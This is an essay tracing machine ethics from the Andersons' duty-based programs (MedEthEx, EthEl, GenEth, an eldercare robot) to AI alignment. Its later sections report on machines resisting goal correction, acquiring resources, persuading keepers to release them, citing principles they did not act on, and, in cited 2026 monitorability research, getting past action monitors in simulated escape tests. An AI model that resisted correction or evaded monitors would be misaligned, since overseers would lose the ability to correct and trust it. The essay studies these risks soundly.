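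These clauses give the right answer in all six training cases but can go badly wrong in a new one. Suppose a driver leaves the lane to avoid a pedestrian, and taking control would steer the car back into the pedestrian's path. The lane clause favors taking control and the harm clause favors leaving the driver alone, so the principle provides no basis for choosing. In Anderson and colleagues' 2021 interview, Michael Anderson suggests that when competing duties are very closely tied, a machine can pick either action once time runs out. That is sensible for a real tie, but the duties are tied here only because the training cases never set lane-keeping against a person's safety. The Andersons acknowledged that six cases could not cover everything an assisted-driving system might do, and expected further cases to refine the principle.

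### The Ethical Turing Test

In the same paper, Anderson and Anderson report an "Ethical Turing Test" of the principles GenEth had produced in four domains: medication reminders, search and rescue, assisted driving, and MedEthEx's dilemma of whether to accept a patient's refusal. Five ethicists each answered 28 multiple-choice questions, and their answers matched the system's in 123 of 140 instances, or 88%. On every question, a majority of the ethicists agreed with the system.

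One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the system every time. The other four agreed with it on 95 of 112 answers, or 85%, with individual rates from 75% to 89%. About 60% of the questions were also training cases, which left only about 11 to test the principles on new cases.

The ethicists disagreed with the system most often about MedEthEx's dilemma. The Andersons remarked that people are less likely to use an autonomous system in such a sensitive area, but they had chosen it because they expected ethicists to agree about it. The test supports a majority view on those questions, not the near-unanimity they had assumed.

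The test is only part of what the Andersons promised in 2007, because it compares decisions but not the principles behind them. The Andersons thought they could raise the score by rewording the questions to bring out the ethical features. That would make the test less informative, because noticing those features is a large part of the work in a real case. The field also has no agreed standard, so the 88% is hard to compare with other groups' results.

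### The eldercare robot

The Andersons built a more capable Nao with Vincent Berenz, a roboticist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, and used GenEth to develop its duties. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) describes simulated and physical versions of the robot, which does much of what the Andersons had imagined in 2010.

The robot first reduces its situation to ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether its battery is low or the patient has refused medication. It then scores six possible actions on seven duties using a decision tree, a branching series of tests on these facts. It uses the learned principle to compare the actions in pairs and rank them, and performs the highest-ranked one. Berenz's software lets it repeat the procedure about ten times a second.

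Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017), in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, show the scores for a situation in which the robot chooses to remind the patient. The table leaves out the duties to prevent harm, avoid non-interaction and prevent immobility, on which every action scored 0.

| Action | Honor commitments | Maintain readiness | Do good to the patient | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
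| Charge | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage the patient | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn the patient | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify the overseer | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Seek a task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Reminding scores 2 points higher than charging on commitments and 2 points lower on readiness. It also scores 2 points higher than seeking a task on commitments and 2 points lower on doing good. The robot reminds the patient because the principle gives a promised reminder priority over both alternatives.

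EthEl had calculated its scores from a doctor's estimates of harm and benefit. The new robot's decision tree learned to score situations from examples that the project's ethicist supplied. This spares the doctor some work, but the crucial judgments are now built into the tree, and the principle sorts the tree's scores even when they are wrong because it cannot check them.

It also made the robot's choices harder to explain. Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018), in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, acknowledged that the existing version could not explain why it took an action, because much of the relevant knowledge was only implicit in the tree, the clauses and the training cases. This was a serious gap, since the Andersons' main argument for explicit ethical agents had been that such agents could cite a principle. Liao and colleagues proposed using formal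 argumentation, a branch of logic in which arguments attack one another and those that withstand attack count as justified. The robot could then explain an action by showing which arguments for it succeeded and which arguments for the alternatives failed.

### Public opinion in place of ethicists

Until then, the method had depended on agreement among ethicists. In 2020 the Andersons and Liao joined Edmond Awad of the University of Exeter to study what to do when experts cannot reach a consensus. In *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion* (Awad, Anderson and colleagues, 2020), they proposed that experts choose the relevant features and that the public's answers be used to break ties. This was a considerable change for the Andersons, who had earlier wanted to keep machines out of areas where ethicists disagree.

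Awad and colleagues took 16 dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable accident. In one, the car can continue and kill two men crossing legally, or swerve and kill one woman crossing illegally. About 1,200 people had given some 15,500 responses to these dilemmas. The team treated the majority's choice in each dilemma as the right answer and scored each action by the numbers of people, women, men, adults, children and law-abiding pedestrians that it spared.

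In all 16 dilemmas, the majority spared the people who were crossing legally, so a single condition on legality would separate every preferred action from its alternative. But the learned principle also contains conditions on the numbers of women, men and children. A car that followed it could treat people differently because of their sex, even though the policy behind the public's answers does not mention sex. The team did not defend using such features, and it cited German guidelines for automated vehicles that strictly prohibit distinctions based on age or gender.

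To get a rule that people could read as a policy, Awad and colleagues also tried an algorithm called Find-S, which starts with the narrowest possible rule and widens it until it covers every positive example. For four of the dilemmas, the worked example in their April 2020 preprint mistakenly uses answers from a policy the team had invented to demonstrate the method, instead of the public's answers. The resulting rule is so loose that it would also permit killing the two law-abiding men to save the woman crossing illegally. With the public's answers, the same procedure produces a rule that requires a legality differential of at least 3, which expresses the policy of sparing those who obey the law. The example shows one advantage of explicit principles, which is that a reader can find such an error by hand.

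The team acknowledged that the Moral Machine's users are mostly college-educated men in their 20s and 30s, that majorities can oppress minorities, and that the experts' choice of features may be biased. The last problem matters most for the method because the public can only choose between options the experts have described.

### Whether to build artificial moral agents

Other critics thought the whole effort misguided. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins (2019) examined six reasons researchers give for building machines that can reason morally: such machines are inevitable, prevent harm, earn public trust, prevent immoral use, reason better than people and help us understand morality. They found none of these convincing. They argued that a machine that might hurt someone needs to be safe, which does not require moral reasoning.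 They concluded that nobody should develop such machines commercially until researchers offer better reasons.

The Andersons and six others replied in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen and colleagues, 2019). They disagreed with each other about several of the six reasons, but all thought the scientific study of artificial moral agents worthwhile. Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan gave a fuller defense in *Making Moral Machines* (2021), arguing that robots are entering rich social settings where they will need moral skills, and that there are strong reasons to continue developing them responsibly.

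Van Wynsberghe and Robbins have the stronger argument about the machines the Andersons actually built. A doctor could reproduce EthEl's behavior with a table of waiting times for each level of harm and benefit, and EthEl would then be an implicit ethical agent in Moor's sense. The case for explicit principles becomes stronger when a machine could face too many situations for anyone to list, as the later eldercare robot began to do. Its ten yes-or-no facts allow up to 1,024 combinations (2¹⁰), although many could never occur.

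### Medical advisors after MedEthEx

MedEthEx had few successors. Lukas Meier and colleagues wrote in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (2022) that researchers had tried to build an algorithmic advisor for clinical ethics only once before, and that it had remained an early prototype. Their system, METHAD, uses the same three principles as MedEthEx. It represents them in a fuzzy cognitive map, a network in which each factor strengthens or weakens others by degrees, and learns the strength of these connections from clinical cases. This lets it handle a wider range of dilemmas than the single type MedEthEx covered. Meier and colleagues called the first results promising but presented the system only as a proof of concept.

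Language models have since let people ask for ethical advice in ordinary prose, without a questionnaire. *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice* (2023) compared advice from an AI system with advice from a human. Participants recruited online had to choose between the two, and they preferred the AI's advice in 311 of 517 choices (60%). MBA students were almost evenly divided, at 135 to 128. Clergy and academic experts in ethics and decision-making chose the AI's advice 61 times and the human's 49 times, not a significant difference. On average, the experts rated the usefulness of the advice 4.94 on a scale from 1 to 7.

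These results come from 2023, and AI systems have improved greatly since then. They concern everyday ethical advice, not decisions at a patient's bedside. They also show only which advice people preferred or found useful, and persuasive advice can be wrong. The test of MedEthEx was stricter but much narrower, because its makers had fixed the right answer to each case in advance.

### Why the original method stayed small

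The Andersons identified some of the limits. They left time and probability to other parts of a system, which would have to work out each action's current score before the principle could compare the actions. This, like their rule against acting where ethicists disagree, made the learning problem manageable but left much of the difficulty of ethical decisions outside the method.

These limits plausibly also kept other developers from adopting it, though this is an inference. Each new field needed its own ethicist, features and cases, and the resulting principle might cover only a handful of actions. A developer who needed so few actions could often write the rules by hand, while one who wanted a general assistant would have to repeat the process for every subject a user might raise. A language model avoids most of this preparation because it can take a case described in the user's own words,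 but it provides no short list of clauses for a doctor to check beforehand.

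## How machine ethics relates to AI alignment

AI alignment aims to make AI systems, including those more capable than people, pursue what their developers and users intend. It overlaps with machine ethics, but many alignment researchers worry about machines far more powerful than a medication reminder. Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison had raised that worry in the paper that the organizers of the 2005 symposium rejected.

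### Hibbard's alternative to rules

In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) described a mind as a set of processes that learn by reinforcement, which means they learn to repeat behavior that earns rewards. The mind also learns a model of the world to work out which action led to a later reward. Hibbard thought people must accept the motives evolution gave them but can design the motives of machines. He proposed rewarding machines for the long-term life satisfaction of all humans, with priority for the least happy, so that a majority could not gain by oppressing a minority.

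Hibbard considered several ways this could go wrong. A machine might raise its score by letting inconsolably unhappy people die, so he suggested that it keep counting the dead at the lowest possible level of happiness. It might also take resources from people to improve its own predictions, so he proposed that it add computing power only when it expects a net gain in human happiness. Critics online had suggested that such a machine would make huge numbers of smiling dolls. Hibbard called this absurd, because a superintelligent machine would recognize people and their happiness better than humans do. His answer doesn't address a machine that can tell dolls from people but is still rewarded for every smile.

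In his *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, Hibbard argued that ethics belongs in the values that drive reinforcement learning. He thought that if designers write ethics directly as logic, the model that a mind learns from experience is liable to override it. He also complained that every symposium paper on implementation except Guarini's used logic. That overstates the case, since Rzepka and Araki counted words on web pages and the Andersons' program Jeremy used arithmetic.

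Hibbard's objection does not affect EthEl, which stops learning once it is in use, so nothing can displace its clauses. The objection matters more for systems that learn most of what they do. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, now put much of their effort into the reward used in training, as Hibbard wanted. *Denevil* (2023), a study of these models' values, describes a common method in which developers use people's feedback to build a reward that represents human preferences, then train the model to increase that reward. The method only partly resembles Hibbard's proposal, because preferring one answer to another is not the same as being satisfied with life.

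### Could an ethical machine turn unethical?

In their 2007 article, the Andersons briefly discussed the fear that a machine might behave ethically at first and later behave unethically for its own advantage. They suspected this fear comes from experience with people, who tend to favor themselves even after learning ethical principles. They cited Eric Dietrich's argument that humans may have evolved a predisposition to unethical behavior because it helped them survive. Machines need not inherit this predisposition, and Dietrich imagined them as "humans 2.0." The Andersons admitted that this might not satisfy everyone, but they thought intelligent machines without an ethical component would be more frightening.

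The answer assumes, as Hibbard's paper does, that people can choose a machine's motives. But a machine can do harm without having evolved to be selfish. Yampolskiy and Fox (2014), in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that an intelligent machine will use all the resources it can get to achieve its goals, unless those goals specify otherwise. Such a machine, if much more powerful than people, would take the energy and materials they need to live.

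Yampolskiy and Fox also argue that such a machine would protect its goals from change, because it would be less likely to achieve its current goals if they were replaced. They borrow an example in which Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not want people killed. This partly supports the Andersons, since a machine with good goals would have a reason to keep them. The greater danger is that the machine's goals are slightly wrong from the start and it resists having them corrected.

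The Andersons' later eldercare robot is a small-scale example of how a machine's job can create a need. In Anderson and colleagues' 2021 interview, Michael Anderson explains that the robot has a duty to maintain itself so that it can keep serving its user, but that this duty should give way when the user is in danger of great harm. This ranking works for a robot with six possible actions, but a designer could not easily list all the ways a more capable machine might acquire resources.

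Language models also weaken the premise that designers start from scratch. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values and behavior the company intends for its AI model Claude, anticipates that Claude's reasoning will draw on human concepts by default, because human text plays such a large part in its training. That text contains plenty of selfishness and deceit, so a model could learn some human failings without having evolved.

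An October 2026 report listed on Anthropic's *Alignment* page describes examples of unintended actions by Claude during evaluations and internal use. A machine can act in ways its developer did not intend without seeking any advantage for itself, and the answer in Anderson and Anderson's 2007 article does not address that possibility.

### Critics who expected superhuman machines

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, opposed machine ethics in *Artificial intelligence safety engineering: Why machine ethics is a wrong approach*. He challenged researchers to develop systems that can prove they are safe even while improving themselves. He and Joshua Fox later cited the 2007 article as part of a boom in machine ethics that, they said, had brought no real progress because most papers were little more than arguments about which school of ethics to implement. This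 criticism is unfair to the Andersons, who built and tested programs.

Yampolskiy and Fox's other criticisms are stronger. They doubt that any single moral code could satisfy all of humanity, and they expect a machine smarter than its makers to find ways around simple constraints. They also point out that a moral test measures how well a machine predicts people's answers, not whether it is motivated to act on them.

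That last criticism applies less to the Andersons' Ethical Turing Test than to tests of language models. A principle from GenEth ranks the robot's actions directly, so the robot has no separate motive to do something else. A language model might answer every question on a moral test correctly and still act differently when it has a task to finish.

Yampolskiy and Fox suggest confining an advanced AI and asking it only "safe questions." For example, a scientist who has developed two possible cures for cancer, each of which would take three years to test, could ask the AI which to try first. A wrong answer could waste three years, but the AI could not introduce a harmful cure, because the scientist designed both. Yampolskiy and Fox treat confinement as a temporary measure because a more intelligent machine might persuade its keepers to release it. Ultimately, they want the AI to have goals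 that cover the whole range of human values, preferably with a mathematical proof of safety. Someone would still have to determine what those values are and state them precisely, so safety engineers would face the central problem of machine ethics in a harder form.

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) kept the name "machine ethics" but wanted a version suited to machines that people could no longer stop. Their chapter, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, appeared in a book that James Moor co-edited. They imagine a genie with almost unlimited power that takes every instruction literally. If told to maximize pleasure, it might fill the universe with tiny digital minds that repeat one pleasant experience forever. If told to minimize human suffering, it might painlessly kill everyone. If told to satisfy human desires, it might alter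 people's brains so that they want only to lie on the ground.

Muehlhauser and Helm also distrust learning from cases, because a machine may pick up a coincidence in its examples. They repeat an old story, perhaps apocryphal, about an army that trained a neural network to find tanks in photographs of a forest. The photographs with tanks came from a sunny day and those without from a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognize shadows. They conclude that the design of a machine's goals must be explicit to be safe, which is close to the Andersons' view.

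They listed Ross's duties, citing the Andersons, among the theories they had no space to discuss, and invited readers to test such theories themselves. EthEl is a convenient test case. Suppose it could also hide a drug in the food of a patient whose refusal is not fully autonomous and who will suffer severe harm without the drug. Leaving the patient alone scores 1 on autonomy. If hiding the drug scores −2, the differential in favor of leaving the patient alone is 3. That satisfies the autonomy clause, so EthEl would not hide the drug. But if someone scores hiding it at −1, perhaps because the patient would never find out, the differential falls to 2, and the harm clause then favors hiding the drug. The principle prevents the deception only if the person who assigns the scores has already recognized how serious it is. The actual EthEl cannot make this mistake because it can only remind, notify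 or wait.

Muehlhauser and Helm recommend basing a machine's goals on the values people would have if they knew more and had reflected further. They call the end point "reflective equilibrium," an idea from Rawls that also guided the Andersons. The Andersons applied it to a few duties in one kind of dilemma, whereas Muehlhauser and Helm would apply it to human values as a whole. Muehlhauser and Helm leave open whose values to use, how to work out what people would want, and whether different people would come to agree.

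Unlike the literal-minded genie, current language models usually understand what a person means by an ordinary request, which removes part of the problem Muehlhauser and Helm described. But understanding a request does not guarantee the motivation to carry it out as intended, which was Yampolskiy and Fox's concern about moral tests.

In *Limitations and risks of machine ethics* (2014), Brundage took a more moderate position, accepting that machine ethics might make ethical behavior more likely in some situations but denying that it could guarantee it, because of the nature of ethics, the limits of computation and the complexity of the world. He added that even a complete technical solution would not be enough to ensure good outcomes for society. For example, a hospital could buy a perfectly considerate reminder robot and use it to justify employing too few nurses. The Andersons never claimed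 that their method would prevent this, and aligning the robot with the hospital's intentions would not prevent it either.

### The Andersons' view in 2021

The Andersons had deliberately kept to near-term systems. In Anderson and colleagues' interview, Michael Anderson said it remained to be seen whether superintelligence would become real. If it did, he thought, people who had given little thought to how such machines should treat them would probably have little say in how they were treated. This is a good reason to start early, but it does not show that a method for choosing between two actions can be developed into one for controlling a superintelligent machine.

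The interviewers also asked about value loading, the problem of getting machines to adopt human values. Susan Anderson did not want to build all human values into machines, because humans are prone to unethical behavior and "we can do better than model human behavior." Muehlhauser and Helm also wanted something better than people's present values, but they hoped to work out what people would want after further reflection, while she looked to ethicists working on particular domains.

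Michael Anderson saw little promise in deep learning, the method of training large neural networks behind today's language models, because it needs a great deal of data and he thought too little existed in ethics. Later in 2021, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a language model trained on 1.7 million examples of people's judgments about everyday situations. Delphi could judge situations described in ordinary words, although users soon found that rewording a question could change its verdict. Language models can also learn about ethics from text that nobody labeled for the purpose. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025), a survey with a section on machine ethics, describes a finding that models trained with human feedback are capable of "moral self-correction" because they follow instructions and have learned complex concepts related to harm.

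Anderson was therefore wrong about the shortage of data, at least for learning moral concepts, but his other objection has held up better. The Andersons complained that deep-learning systems learn from unvetted data in a way nobody can inspect, and they doubted that anyone could guarantee ethical behavior from them. They expected that people would not accept such systems without a guarantee, but people have. The AI Security Institute, a research body within the British government, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers increasingly deploy AI systems as agents for long tasks but still cannot guarantee that the systems will always behave as intended.

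### Whose judgments count

MedEthEx learned from the judgments of a few bioethicists. Susan Anderson still defended ethicists' expertise in 2021, but discussions with Edmond Awad had persuaded her that the public should have a say about driverless cars. She expected such cars to cause fewer deaths than human drivers, and hoped that people would accept them more readily if a majority chose how the cars behave in a fatal emergency. Her argument is mainly about public acceptance and does not show that the majority's choices are right.

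For a general-purpose language model, the developer usually decides which values the model should have. Anthropic treats its constitution as the final authority on its vision for Claude. Many people inside and outside the company contributed to it, as did several Claude models. Joe Carlsmith, one of the contributors, discussed writing such documents in a talk at Yale Law School, published as *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (Carlsmith, 2026). OpenAI publishes a comparable document, the Model Spec, for its own models.

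The Andersons had an easier task than the developers of a general assistant, because they could choose a dilemma on which they expected ethicists to agree. A general assistant has to respond to people who disagree about almost everything. In *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’*, Sibarium (2026) profiled the ethicists behind Claude's constitution for the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site. As the title suggests, not all of them share the Andersons' belief that ethics has objectively right answers. Publishing the constitution lets outsiders see and criticize its values, but not vote on them. Hibbard had wanted democratic governments to regulate the values of superintelligent machines because he thought the stakes were too high for anyone else to decide.

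### What the machine learns

MedEthEx started with judgments about cases and produced a principle. Anthropic's training works largely in the other direction, from written principles to behavior. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to written principles. It then judges which of two answers fits the principles better, and these judgments provide the reward for further training. The method thus combines written ethics and reinforcement, which Hibbard contrasted, because the written principles help determine which answers are rewarded.

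*Claude's new constitution* (2026) explains that Anthropic now states the reasons for its intentions as well as the intentions. According to Sibarium, the constitution is meant to instill good judgment and ethical character rather than impose a fixed list of rules and decision procedures. In 2007, the Andersons set aside theories of character because they were concerned only with what machines do. A few duties were enough to compare EthEl's two actions, but nobody could list in advance all the actions open to a general assistant.

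This flexibility can make advice less consistent. Michael Anderson thought the main thing machine ethics could offer was consistent and impartial treatment of similar cases. MedEthEx gives the same answer whenever the scores are the same. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models*, however, cites research in which prompt design influenced the stance a language model took. A doctor who described the same refusal to a language model in two ways might therefore get different advice. MedEthEx avoids this problem only if the doctor answers its questions the same way each time.

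### Whether the principle drives the behavior

EthEl decides what to do by applying its principle directly. If a programmer changes the minimum in the harm clause from 1 to 2, EthEl will wait longer before reporting a patient who refuses a drug that prevents harm, and anyone can calculate how much longer. The effect of changing a sentence in Claude's constitution can't be calculated this way. The constitution influences training, which changes a very large number of numerical settings in a neural network, and people can only learn how the behavior has changed by observing it. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behavior might not always reflect the constitution and has committed to reporting where it doesn't.

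A language model can also justify an action by citing a principle it did not act on. People do something similar. Muehlhauser and Helm describe an experiment in which men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the researchers sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. Very few noticed, and the rest readily explained why they preferred the face they had rejected. A fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence of what caused a choice. A researcher can test a model's explanation by changing the factor it cites and checking whether the action changes too.

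Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives people more to check than a justification after the fact. Developers often have a second AI system monitor this reasoning and the model's actions so that it can stop the model before it causes harm. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at the AI Security Institute found that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. The Institute reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. In tests where models were told to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions.

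These findings weaken the Andersons' main argument for explicit ethical agents as applied to language models. The argument works only if a machine acts on the principle it cites, as EthEl was built to do. The findings do not show that models' stated reasons are usually false, and the institute maintains that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

### When the system is wrong

If EthEl makes a mistake, a patient may miss a dose or an overseer may receive an unnecessary message. This can be serious, but it affects one patient at a time, and a programmer can trace the mistake to a clause or a score and correct it. A flaw in a widely used language model can affect many people at once, and its developer may not be able to find a single cause. The developer can retrain the model, but must then check whether retraining fixed the problem without creating others.

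Muehlhauser and Helm's genie cannot be corrected, because it enforces its first instructions forever. Developers can still retrain current systems or switch them off. But people can correct only the mistakes they notice, so the decline in monitorability still matters. The Andersons could leave this problem aside because EthEl had no way to hide what it did.

### Influence and resemblance

Some alignment researchers have cited the Andersons' work. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) cites GenEth and the Andersons' 2011 paper on prima facie duties, along with Hooker and Kim's criticism of relying on intuitions. *Unpacking the Ethical Value Alignment in Big Models* (2023) lists both the Andersons' 2004 workshop paper and the paper that introduced Constitutional AI in its references. *Denevil* begins its discussion of related work with Moor's machine ethics before turning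 to language models. Yampolskiy and Fox also cite the 2007 article, but as an example of what they wanted to replace.

These citations show that the two fields share some literature, but not that alignment researchers took their methods from the Andersons. The main training methods come from reinforcement learning and language modeling, and none uses duty differentials or inductive logic programming. Claude's constitution resembles the Andersons' program in stating ethical principles that people can read and dispute. This resemblance is not evidence of influence, since people have written down principles for machines at least since Asimov's laws of robotics.
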